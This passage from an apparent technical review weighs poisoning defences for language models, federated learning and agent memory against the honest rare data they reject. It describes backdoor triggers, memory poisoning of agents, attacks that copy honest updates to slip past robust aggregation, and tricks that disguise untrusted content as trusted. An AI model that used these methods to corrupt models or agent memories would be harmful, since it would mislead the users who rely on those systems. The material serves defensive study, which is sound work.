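They tested GraSP on Waterbirds, a set of 11,788 images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The rare groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. In a corrupted version, they reversed 2% of the labels and distorted another 3% of the images. They used the adjusted Rand index to score how well the groups GraSP found matched the true groups, where 1 is a perfect match and a random grouping scores about 0. GraSP scored 0.75 both with and without the corruption, while the same clustering on the images' features instead of their gradients scored 0.04. The advantage was smaller on real data, with scores of 0.55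 against 0.30 on COMPAS and 0.26 against 0.21 on CivilComments.

Better groups did not always produce a better model. Accuracy on the worst-served group in COMPAS stayed at about 47%. On CivilComments it rose from 47% to 68%, but the paper reports the same result for the corrupted Waterbirds images, which suggests a copying error in one of them. On clean Waterbirds, two rival methods did better than GraSP.

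GraSP depends on groups forming clusters while bad data stays scattered, and Zeng and colleagues tested it only on accidental corruption. A fraudster who sends twelve similar messages produces twelve similar gradients, which GraSP could mistake for those of a neglected group, training the model to serve him better. If only one patient has an unusual need, her message would be an isolated point and GraSP would discard it.

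### Judging updates without seeing the data

In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a central server. The server combines the updates, usually as an average weighted by how much data each client has, and sends out the new model for another round (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*). The server can't inspect the data, so it has to look for signs of an attack in the updates.

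Krum is a well-known rule for rejecting outlying updates. *Fairis* (2026), a paper on attacks that make models unfair, describes it as selecting the update closest to its nearest neighbours and discarding outliers. With $n$ clients, at most $f$ of them attackers, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the lowest total. With five clients and at most one attacker, an update needs two close neighbours to get a low total.

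Suppose five clinics train a shared assistant, and each update changes a single weight. A fraudster runs Clinic D and keeps his update close to the others. Clinic E is honest, but most of its patients write in a language the other clinics seldom see, so its data requires a bigger change.

| Clinic | Update | Two nearest neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | B, C | 0.10 |
| B | 1.1 | A, C | 0.05 |
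| C | 1.3 | B, D | 0.08 |
| D (fraudster) | 1.5 | C, B | 0.20 |
| E (honest, rare language) | 3.0 | D, C | 5.14 |

Krum uses only B's update. Leaving out A and C harms their patients little because their data resembles B's. The model learns nothing from E, whose score is about 25 times the fraudster's. If E's patients are the same next month, Krum will probably reject it again. Adding two more clinics with patients like E's would not get E accepted, because each new clinic also raises the number of neighbours that Krum counts.

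Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Attack of the Tails*, in simulations with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, as trucks. In one experiment, the researchers divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates per round, occasionally accepted the honest clients' updates, but only when several of those clients happened to take part in the same round.

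In another experiment, 90 clients held similar shares of CIFAR-10, and one honest client, Client 0, held an extra 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes. With Krum, the model resisted the attack but performed poorly on the WOW planes, because Krum rejected Client 0's updates as too different. With no defence, the model learned from Client 0 and performed more equally across clients, but it also learned the attacker's backdoor. Krum uses only one update per round, so it rejects almost every client each time. This hurt Client 0 because no other client held pictures like its own.

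Attackers who could send any update they liked, and who kept its size within limits, got past every defence Wang and colleagues tried, including Krum. Krum sometimes made such an attack stronger by accepting the poisoned update and ignoring the honest ones.

Later papers recognise that defences can reject honest clients. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a review of 121 papers, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) cite 2023 work by Touat and Bouchenak on defences that misclassify under-represented clients as adversaries. They add that robustness research often acknowledges these false positives and includes ways to correct them. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) reports that three robust training methods can make a model unfair.

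*FUSE* (2026) measures how often a poison filter rejects the clients that fairness methods are meant to help. It studies a form of federated learning that multiplies each client's update by a power of that client's loss, so that badly served clients count for more. If the power is 1, a client's update is six times as large at a loss of 3 as at a loss of 0.5. An attacker can enlarge an update by the same factor, so a filter cannot tell an attacker from a badly served client by size alone. The *FUSE* filter compares each update's make-up with a reference direction for each class, using a small trusted dataset. It rejected 0% to 9.7% of the honest high-loss updates across tests, and improved accuracy under the worst attack by 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points over the strongest rival.

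The filter's theory assumes that clients differ in how often each class occurs, but that examples within a class look alike across clients. That could hold for a hospital that sees more cases of one disease, but it would not hold for Clinic E, whose bookings and complaints are in a different language from everyone else's.

### Dialects, second languages and small languages

All the measured rejections of rare data come from images and weight updates, and there is much less evidence on text. Published rejection rates for text filters, such as Bhowmik's 0.4% for an anomaly detector on agent memory, are averages over all the honest text in a test. They don't show how often a filter rejects text from people who write in a minority dialect, a second language or a small language. Research on data cleaning has a similar gap. Sudlow, Naline and Bouchenak (2026), in *Automated Data Error Cleaning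 Impact on Federated Learning Utility and Fairness*, write that existing methods focus on accuracy and that their effects on fairness remain largely unexplored.

A perplexity filter can reject honest messages in a dialect that was rare in its language model's training data, because the model will predict the dialect badly and give those messages high scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the dialect's scores are one standard deviation above the majority's. On the bell curve used earlier, a threshold that rejects 1% of the majority's messages then rejects about 9% of the dialect's. If the dialect makes up 2% of messages, the overall rejection rate for honest messages is still only about 1.2%.

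Toxicity classifiers can make a similar mistake. Zeng and colleagues explain that people online direct so much abuse at certain identities that training data contains too few harmless comments mentioning them. A classifier can then learn to treat the mention itself as toxic. If an operator used it to filter data, it could reject comments in which people describe themselves.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. In the tests of DORO, a classifier trained the ordinary way labeled 92% of CivilComments correctly on average but only 65% in the worst of 16 overlapping groups. The errors in that group could be harmless comments that it flagged or toxic ones that it missed, so 35% is not a false positive rate. The classifier was also trained to detect toxicity, not poison. The closest example from a poison filter is the judge in *Phantom Transfer*, which removed ordinary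 British phrases when checking for pro-British bias. Draganov and colleagues did not measure how often it would reject British users' data.

### How a rejected group stays unusual

Rejecting a group's data in one update makes rejection in the next more likely. If a group supplies 10% of the data and the filter removes half of it and nothing else, the group's share of the update falls to 5.3%. The model then improves less for that group than for everybody else, so the group's messages keep getting high scores. If the operator also refits the reference to the data that passed, its centre moves further towards the majority.

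The users may also leave. Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that retrains on data from its remaining users. If $\lambda_t$ is the number of users from a group at step $t$, $\nu$ the fraction who stay and $b$ the number of newcomers, then

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\nu\lambda_t+b$$

The worse the model serves a group, the smaller $\nu$ becomes. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and almost equal accuracy. Small random differences in accuracy left one group with slightly fewer users, training then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the smaller group remained. This happened without a filter, and a filter that rejected the smaller group's data would add to the decline.

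They also tested autocomplete systems built from 366,361 tweets, varying the share of African-American English from 10% to 90%. Crowd workers typed tweets in either that dialect or standard American English, and gave 1,000 responses about whether they were satisfied and would keep using the system. The researchers then simulated how the user base would change. Compared with ordinary training, DRO raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for the majority. If retention stays at $\nu$ and $b$ newcomers join at each step, the group settles at $b/(1-\nu)$ users. With 1,000 newcomers per step, that is about 3,300 users under ordinary training and 6,700 under DRO. The workers were copying assigned tweets, so the test shows how well the systems suited the dialect, but not whether its speakers would stay.

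Comments from the workers suggested that they valued completions of slang more than those of common words. Slang is the part of a message that a perplexity filter is most likely to remove.

Newcomers from a rare group are most at risk of being mistaken for attackers. The model has learned little from people like them, and they may arrive one at a time, too few to form a cluster or to have close neighbours under Krum. They also have no history with the service, which counts against them if it bases trust on reputation. Taik and colleagues note that when a defence misclassifies an honest client, the client's reputation can suffer, and the client can be excluded from later training, lose payments and have fewer chances to collaborate. They warn that this can erode trust and discourage people from taking part.

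### What happens to the same users without a filter

Defenders of filters can reply that poisoned data may also harm rare groups the most. Wang and colleagues designed attacks around rare inputs, and warn that the resulting failures could mainly affect small groups, such as people from particular ethnic groups or people with uncommon handwriting. They mislabelled photographs of people in traditional dress in one attack, and labelled handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s in another. Such attacks are hard to notice because overall accuracy stays high.

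Attackers can also target fairness directly. *Fairis* describes attackers who keep the model's overall accuracy close to normal, and only the differences between groups are abnormal. Their updates fall within the ordinary range, so filters based on distance miss them. Such a filter could therefore reject a rare group's honest data and still accept an attack that harms the group.

Taik and colleagues suggest asking whether excluding a legitimate client does more harm than missing an adversary. For a rare group, the answer depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a model that learns from the group's data is 80% accurate for its members, a model whose filter rejects that data is 60% accurate, and an attack would cut these figures to 30% and 55%. The filter is then better for the group only when the chance of an attack is above 44%. If attackers can get past the filter, as the careful ones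 did with Krum, it lowers the group's accuracy whether or not anyone attacks.

Honest data from a rare group can protect that group. Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients the same kind of rare images as the attacker, but with the correct labels. The attack grew weaker as honest clients held more of these images, apparently because their training erased the backdoor. The attack was still fairly strong when they held half of the images. A defence that rejects these clients also removes the data that weakens the attack.

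## Could any filter separate real novelty from poison by looking at the data alone?

A better filter could avoid many of the errors described so far, but some would remain. If an attacker sends the same data that honest users would have sent, a filter that looks only at the data has to treat the attacker and the honest users the same way.

### The same messages in two worlds

Suppose the clinic has changed its telephone number, and twelve patients report the new one. In a second case, the clinic has kept its old number, and a fraudster sends the same twelve messages. A filter that sees only the messages must treat them the same way in both cases. Accepting them lets in poison in the second case, while rejecting them loses real news in the first. Making the decision partly random doesn't help, because a filter that rejects such messages 30% of the time loses 30% of the real news and lets in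 70% of the poison.

The fraudster's messages match what honest patients would send if the number had changed, and the operator doesn't know whether it has. Koh and colleagues argue that harmful poison must look different from clean data, but they compare the poison with honest data collected under the same facts. The fraudster's messages do differ from what honest patients would send when the number hasn't changed, but the operator would need to know that it hasn't to make that comparison.

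Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) make the same argument about federated learning in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The server cannot tell whether a participant's strange update is an attack, which it should ignore, or comes from rare and valuable data.

*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves a version of this result for controllers that learn to run a machine from stored records of its behaviour. Suppose a machine has a temperature sensor and a second sensor that reads pressure plus temperature. An attacker who can edit the second sensor's records subtracts the temperature from each one. The records now match those of a different machine, whose second sensor reads pressure alone. If the operator doesn't know how the sensors work, any detector that accepts honest records from that other machine must also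 accept the altered ones. Knowing how many sensors the attacker could have tampered with doesn't help. Knowing how each sensor's reading depends on the state of the machine can help, because the operator can then check the sensors against one another.

They also prove that unprotected records are useless for designing a controller with a worst-case guarantee. By analogy, an operator who wanted a guarantee against every possible attacker could learn nothing from anonymous messages.

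### How much error is unavoidable

Poison usually differs from honest novelty to some extent, and the size of the difference sets a limit on how well any filter can do. Let $Q$ be the probability distribution of honest novel examples and $P$ the distribution of poison. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, measure the gap between two distributions with the total variation distance,

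$$\delta(Q,P)=\max_{A}\,\lvert Q(A)-P(A)\rvert$$

where $A$ can be any set of possible examples. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example.

Suppose, for illustration, that reports of new telephone numbers come in three kinds.

| Kind of message | Honest reports | Fraudulent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 70% | 55% |
| Complaint about the old number | 20% | 15% |
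| Message with a web link | 10% | 30% |

Messages with links are the set with the largest difference, so the distance is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A filter that rejects every message with a link loses 10% of the honest reports and misses 70% of the fraudulent ones, so its two error rates add up to 0.8.

No other filter can get a lower total. If a filter rejects the examples in a set $R$, its false positive rate on novel examples is $Q(R)$ and its miss rate is $1-P(R)$. Their sum is

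$$Q(R)+1-P(R)=1-\big(P(R)-Q(R)\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta(Q,P)$$

because no set has a difference larger than $\delta$. A filter that uses chance is a mixture of fixed rules, so it can't beat the best of them. This is the single-example case of a theorem that Wang, Levine and Feizi prove for datasets of any size.

| Distance | Smallest possible sum of the two error rates | Miss rate if the filter rejects 1% of novel examples | Miss rate if it rejects 10% |
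|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | at least 99% | at least 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | at least 79% | at least 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | at least 9% | could be 0% |

At a distance of 0, the filter does no better than guessing. At 0.9 it can be useful, but if it keeps 99% of the novel examples, it still lets in about one in eleven poisoned examples.

At a distance of 0.2, a filter that misses no more than 10% of the poison must reject at least 70% of the novel examples. If novel examples are rare, these rejections will barely raise the overall false positive rate.

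Judging several messages together can help. By the theorem, the sum is at least $1-n\delta$ for $n$ examples drawn independently from the same distribution. At a distance of $\delta = 0.02$, the sum for a single message is at least 0.98, so the operator is almost guessing. For twelve messages, the lower bound falls to 0.76. But the operator has to know that the twelve belong together, and if the distance is 0, no number of messages is enough.

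Attackers also benefit when honest news is rare. Wang, Levine and Feizi show that an attacker can make a dataset of $N$ examples from one distribution indistinguishable from a dataset from another by altering $\delta N$ examples on average, where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the distributions. Suppose a night when the clinic has changed its number differs from an ordinary night only in that 12 in 100,000 messages report the change. Then $\delta$ is 0.00012, and a fraudster can make an ordinary night of 100,000 messages look like a night with real news by altering only about twelve of them.

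The conjecture in the paper's title generalises this: if a model needs at least $n$ clean examples to learn something, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. The paper proves this in several simplified settings, including one where learning about one input doesn't help with any other, so the model can only memorise. Telephone numbers are much like that, since knowing one clinic's number doesn't help predict another's. If 100,000 messages were spread evenly over 8,000 clinics, the most poison a defence could tolerate for each clinic would be on the order of a dozen messages, although the theorem doesn't determine the exact multiple.

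### Backdoors as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that someone defending an image classifier cannot distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data.

In one demonstration, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, without changing the labels. The labels were still correct and the images fairly plausible, but the trained model became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a photograph of something else. In another demonstration, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make the model answer "tennis ball". The tennis ball fits most definitions of a backdoor, although nobody planted it.

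So every defence has to assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. Some assume that poisoned examples stand apart inside the model's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can design poison that doesn't. Some assume that the trigger is small, which the hat is not. Others guarantee that no small attack can succeed, but they assume that the model needs only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Khaddaj and colleagues consider that unrealistic because many useful features appear in only a few examples, as a clinic's new number would.

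Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature $\phi$ is anything an example either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on an example with the feature when exactly $k$ other examples with it are in the training data. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

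They assume that at a chosen value of $k$, the backdoor is stronger than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples. They base this on what an attacker needs. On triggered inputs, a model trained on no poisoned examples should fail to give the answer the attacker wants, and a model trained on all of them should give it, so performance must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

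To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 small models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and estimated how much each training image helps or harms the model's performance on every other image. Poisoned images help one another a great deal, so the method searches for a group of images with unusually large effects on one another. An exact search is impractical, so they ran a quick approximate search many times, scored each image by how often it ended up in a group, and removed the 10% with the highest scores (20% in one of the eight tests).

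The table shows accuracy on images containing the trigger in three of those tests. Higher accuracy means the backdoor works less well. The rival method, from Jin and colleagues, assumes that poisoned examples don't improve a model's performance on clean ones.

| Attack | Share poisoned | No defence | Jin and colleagues' method | Strongest-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 20% | 86% | 85% |
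| Correct labels, altered images | 1.5% | 76% | 86% | 84% |
| Correct labels, trigger only | 10% | 52% | 71% | 85% |

The strongest-feature method kept this accuracy between 83% and 85% across eight tests. The rival did better in six tests but much worse in one where the poisoned examples had correct labels, which violated the rival's assumption. The strongest-feature method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

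The method also discards a lot of honest data. When 1.5% of 50,000 images are poisoned, only 750 are poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the 5,000 images it removes are honest, or about 8.6% of all the honest images. Those images are likely to be unusual, because the method looks for images that strongly help one another.

### When honest novelty is the strongest feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* illustrates feature strength with unpoisoned data. Adding a photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, while adding another picture with sky or grass changes little. A new feature in legitimate data is therefore strong for the same reason that a poisoned feature is.

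The clinic's new number fits this description. Suppose the model gives the new number with a probability of 0.001 when it trains on none of the twelve reports and 0.6 when it trains on all of them. Each report then adds about 0.05 on average, whoever sent it. Training on some of the reports also makes the rest easier to predict. Because the method always looks for the strongest feature of a given size, it will find one even in clean data. If no attack took place that night, that feature could easily be the new number, and the method would remove it.

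A filter would be less likely to reject some real changes. If thousands of users gradually start writing shorter messages, each message changes the model only a little. A new number that hundreds of patients have already reported would also be a weak feature, because one more report adds almost nothing. The filter would be most likely to reject real news that the model cannot infer from anything else and that a few people report in similar words.

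In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the poison was enough to teach the model the backdoor fully, so adding more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimate separated poisoned from honest images with an AUC of only 0.61. This rose to 0.99 when they trained each model on 30% of the data instead of half, but an operator who didn't know how much poison there was would have trouble choosing the right fraction. They tested only backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with no honest news added, so the experiments don't show how often the method would confuse honest news with poison. Training 100,000 models every night would also be infeasible if each were a large language model.

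### Arguments that poison is detectable

*ASSET* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that poisoned and clean examples come from distributions that don't overlap. The total variation distance between them is then 1, so a perfect detector exists. This holds if every poisoned image carries a pattern that no honest image could contain, but not for the hats or for a plain sentence with a telephone number in it. Even when a perfect detector exists, an operator would still have to find it without knowing what the poison looks like.

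*ASSET* detects poisoned data using a small set of images known to be clean. It trains the model in two opposing ways, whose effects cancel out on data that resembles the clean set but leave poisoned examples with a high loss. Legitimate novel examples would probably also have a high loss, because they are missing from the clean set too.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that an effective trigger attack can always be detected with better-than-chance accuracy, however much computing power the attacker has. Their test uses conformal prediction, which builds a region from past examples that should contain the next one with a chosen probability. This works if the examples are exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't affect their probability. The operator builds one 90% region from a clean dataset and another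 from a suspect one. If the two datasets are independent and exchangeable, a new example should fall in both regions at least 81% of the time. A much lower rate means the suspect data has changed. On two image datasets, the test's error rates were close to those of the best existing method.

The proof covers a narrower case than the two-worlds argument, so the two don't conflict. The test detects a change in a source that was once clean. An honest shift is also a change, and researchers already use conformal prediction to detect such shifts. The proof also covers only attacks that add a trigger to existing labelled examples. Esfandiari and colleagues say their definition excludes attacks that add new examples to create a misleading pattern, so the proof doesn't cover the clinic fraud, which adds new examples and has no trigger.

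### When honest participants differ

In federated learning, the two-worlds argument gives a lower limit on a model's error, and the limit grows as honest participants differ more. The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues uses a simple case. Suppose ten clinics train a model with one weight, and each clinic's loss is half the squared distance between the weight and the value that suits its patients. That value is 0 for nine clinics and 10 for the tenth.

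The best weight for the honest clinics is 1, the average of all ten, if the tenth clinic is honest, and 0 if it is a fraudster pretending to have such patients. The server receives the same information in both cases, so it has to choose the same weight. The safest choice is 0.5, which raises the honest clinics' average loss by 0.125 in either case. If the tenth clinic's value were 20 instead of 10, the unavoidable increase would be 0.5, four times as much.

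Averages also understate the effect on the unusual clinic. If the tenth clinic is honest and the server chooses 0.5 instead of 1, that clinic's loss rises by about 4.6, while the loss of each of the other nine falls by 0.375.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove a more general limit. Suppose there are $n$ participants, and $f$ of them are malicious, with $0<f<n/2$. The server doesn't know which ones. Each honest participant $i$ has a loss $L_i$, and the aim is to minimise the honest average $L$. Two numbers, $G$ and $B$, limit how much the honest participants disagree about which way to move the weights $\theta$:

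$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2$$

At the best model for the honest group, the average gradient $\nabla L$ is zero, so $G$ limits the disagreement that remains there. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement can grow further away. The theorem requires $G>0$ and assumes that the curvature of $L$ lies between a positive number $\mu$ and some larger number. Under these conditions, an algorithm can guarantee a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible only if

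$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, $\mu=1$ and $B=0$, the unavoidable error is $G^2/64$. Doubling $G$ quadruples it. If $B^2$ is 4 instead, the error is $G^2/32$, and if $B^2$ is 8, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the error. Training longer doesn't change these limits. Allouah and colleagues also show that a robust form of gradient descent comes close to the limit on error.

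In an experiment on handwritten digits, each participant held images of only one digit. Four well-known aggregation rules, including Krum, all failed once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious. Earlier theory had put the limit at half.

Suppose there are $h$ honest clinics, $k$ of them have patients who write in a rare language, and one weight affects only those patients. The smallest $B^2$ that fits is then $h/k-1$, and the condition on $f$ reduces to $f<k$, so the honest clinics that serve these patients must outnumber the malicious ones. If only one honest clinic serves them, a single malicious clinic removes the guarantee.

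Large models can avoid part of the problem. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if one model can fit every honest participant's data at once, the remaining disagreement $G$ is zero, and training can reach the true optimum as long as the share of attackers is small enough. As the honest participants come to agree, an attacker's updates stand out more. For example, a large model could serve patients in every language, although the rare-language clinics would still have to outnumber the attackers. But it could not fit two different answers to "What is the clinic's number?"

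They also built an attack that no filter can detect from the updates. Each malicious participant copies one honest participant's updates exactly, so that participant's data influences the model too much. On handwritten digits, with 5 attackers among 25 participants who held different data, accuracy was 37% with Krum and 64% with a rule that takes the median of each weight. Plain averaging, with no defence, reached 93%. The copied updates came from honest data, so they did little harm until the defences discarded everyone else's updates.

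### What the attacker has to know

These proofs assume an attacker who can reproduce honest data. Shinohara and colleagues give theirs full knowledge of the machine and its records, which they call unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case. A fraudster who fakes a change of number has to guess how patients would report it. Real patients might mention a recorded message on the old line, disagree about the date, or ask whether the opening hours have changed too. If he guesses badly, the distance between his messages and honest ones could be closer to 0.9 than to 0, and a filter could catch most of them. Simple filters stopped many of the cruder attacks described earlier, but the poison in *Phantom Transfer* survived every defence that used only the data.

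How often an operator will be wrong depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the error rates in the bound. If one in a thousand groups of similar reports is fraudulent, an operator who accepts them all makes one mistake in a thousand, even when the distance is 0. But attackers may notice and send more fraudulent reports.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that whoever trains certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor in the finished weights without poisoning any data.

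All these limits apply to filters that have only the suspect data. Shinohara and colleagues show how much a little trusted information can help. They assume the attacker can edit the stored records of some sensors but not others, and cannot touch new measurements. The controller first runs on the protected records alone. Once it has varied its inputs enough, it uses the new measurements to reconstruct part of the original records that the attacker may have altered, and then goes back to using every sensor. This works if the protected sensors are enough to determine the machine's state. For the clinic, a protected record would be one the fraudster cannot write, such as the clinic's own entry in an official register.

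## What can be learned from who sent the data and how people reacted to it?

Operators seldom have a protected record, such as the clinic's entry in an official register, to check every message against. But they usually know something beyond the text, such as its provenance (which user, channel or source it came from), what the sender has sent before, or how people reacted to the model's work. This evidence can distinguish messages with identical text, though attackers can fake much of it.

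### A preference for trusted channels

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured what provenance adds for an agent that stores memories but never changes its weights. The agent used Aegis, memory software from Karunanidhi's own company. For each question, Aegis retrieves fifteen stored memories, and a language model answers from those alone. The attack test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a public benchmark that hides the evidence for each question among about 50 past chat sessions.

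For every question, a language model invented a false answer and wrote three short chat exchanges that stated it as fact. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false exchanges gave the number as 15. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store and were not tuned to get past a defence. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A false memory ranked first for every question, and false memories filled three of the fifteen retrieved places.

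Aegis also screens the content of each memory before storing it. Fixed rules check for malformed input, passwords and injected instructions, and a language model checks memories from doubtful channels. In a separate test, the full screen caught 83.2% of the attacks that hide instructions in a tool's output, and it flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks. The screen rejected none of the 360 false memories, because they contained no instructions and a claim such as how many playlists somebody has can't be verified from its text alone.

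The remaining defence was the ranking. Aegis gives each memory a trust value $\tau$ according to its channel: 0.7 for the user's own conversations, and 0 for web pages, tool outputs and other untrusted channels. Leaving out three smaller terms, a memory's score is

$$\text{score}=w_s\cdot\text{sim}+w_t\cdot\tau$$

where $\text{sim}$ is its similarity to the question, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much similarity and trust count. Suppose an untrusted memory is more similar to the question than a trusted one by an amount $d$. It gains $w_s d$ from similarity and loses $w_t\Delta$ from trust, where $\Delta=0.7$ is the gap between the two trust values. It therefore ranks higher only if

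$$d>\frac{w_t\,\Delta}{w_s}$$

The right-hand side is the trust margin, the lead in similarity that an untrusted memory needs.

| Setting | $w_s$ | $w_t$ | Trust margin | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provenance term | – | 0 | 0 | 30.0% |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| Raised | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% |

The false memories reused the questions' wording, so their similarity to the questions was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. This difference was well above the default margin, so Aegis's default defence had no measurable effect. With the margin raised, a false memory ranked first for only 2% of the questions.

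The raised setting works by almost completely shutting out untrusted memories. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so no untrusted memory can outrank a trusted one whose similarity is above about 0.46. Suppose an agent reads a clinic's new telephone number on the clinic's website and stores it as an untrusted memory with a similarity of 0.95 to the question. A trusted old chat that mentions the clinic has a similarity of 0.5. The website's memory scores $0.45\times0.95\approx0.43$, and the old chat ranks higher with $0.45\times0.5+0.35\times0.7=0.47$.

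Karunanidhi tested this drawback by labelling the genuine evidence as untrusted and adding no poison. Accuracy was 85.8% without the provenance term and 4.2% with the raised weight, and in the second case the agent did not retrieve the evidence for any question. It mostly answered that it did not know, which does less harm than repeating a falsehood. Real systems would seldom receive all their evidence through untrusted channels, but Karunanidhi estimates that the loss is proportional, so a system that receives 10% of its evidence that way would fail on about 10% of its answerable questions.

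The defence looks better in a third test, where harmless untrusted content made up 18.7% of the store. The raised weight lifted accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. But none of that harmless content held an answer, so excluding it also removed distractions, and Karunanidhi treats the 70% as an upper limit.

From these results, Karunanidhi argues that no weight is usable, because any weight strong enough to stop an attacker who imitates the question also excludes honest untrusted content. The experiments test only two weights and one similarity measure, so the claim about weights in between is based on arithmetic. Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota that would cap the share of retrieved memories from untrusted channels but also reserve some space for such memories.

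Nobody had tested the quota when the paper appeared, and the attack figures suggest a problem with it. False memories filling three of fifteen places cut accuracy to 30%, so a quota of three would have let in the whole attack. With a quota of one, the only place would go to whichever untrusted memory was worded most like the question, whether honest or false. A quota should help honest untrusted memories most when nobody is attacking that particular question.

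Similarly, an operator can give examples from less trusted channels less influence on updates to a model's weights. This would not help with the clinic's number, since patients and the fraudster write through the same chat window.

### Labels that an attacker can change

Karunanidhi's tests assume that every label is correct. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways untrusted content can come to look trusted. An agent may summarise a web page, and the note then looks like the agent's own. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker wrote. An attacker may also plant the same claim in several places, so the copies seem to confirm one another.

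Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) find in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents have no robust way to track where stored entries came from, and that an agent condensing its history treats repetition as a sign of importance. Training can also lose track of sources, so if the clinic assistant rewrites users' messages as questions and answers before its nightly update, the rewritten text needs to carry the sender's label.

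Louck's remedy is to give each piece of data a fixed trust label when it arrives, based on the channel it came through. Anything derived from several pieces of data inherits the label of the least trusted one, so a summary of a web page is as untrusted as the page. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, based on untrusted information only if two independent trusted sources confirm the information or the user approves that exact action. In tests on eight frontier models, attacks that disguised the origin of the data succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. They never succeeded against Louck's defence, which still allowed the legitimate actions.

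The guarantee depends on the first label being right, so an attacker who controls a trusted tool can still do damage. It also covers only the agent's actions, not its answers. The agent would refuse to send money based on a planted note, but it could still pass on a planted telephone number if it showed where the number came from.

### Judging the sender as well as the message

An operator who cannot separate people by channel can still look at what each person has sent before. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this on a model that learns from its users' labels by changing its weights. They divided 200 messages among simulated users, who each labelled about ten as safe or unsafe. Helpers labelled correctly, and trolls reversed 80% of their labels. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and tested it on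 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

The defences all start by training models on part of the data and comparing their predictions with the labels in the rest. Per-example removal drops each label that doesn't match the prediction. Per-user removal drops everything from a user who has too many mismatches. A combined method drops the worst users and then the remaining mismatched labels, while a soft method scores each label based partly on the label itself and partly on the user's other labels.

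The table gives the classifier's error rate. In the last column, half of the users are trolls who send only messages that are abusive but not obviously so, and who label them all safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Half trolls, reversed labels | Half trolls, disguised abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 38% |
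| Combined | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' bad data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Sender history helped against trolls who reversed labels, but only when combined with a judgment of each label. Dropping whole users did worse than dropping single labels because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. When all users were honest, the defences raised the error by at most two points. On these figures, the combined method would lower the error by 19 points when half the users are trolls and raise it by one point when all are honest. But the clinic's fraudster sends only twelve messages in 100,000, and Ju and colleagues did not test the defences on populations with only a few trolls.

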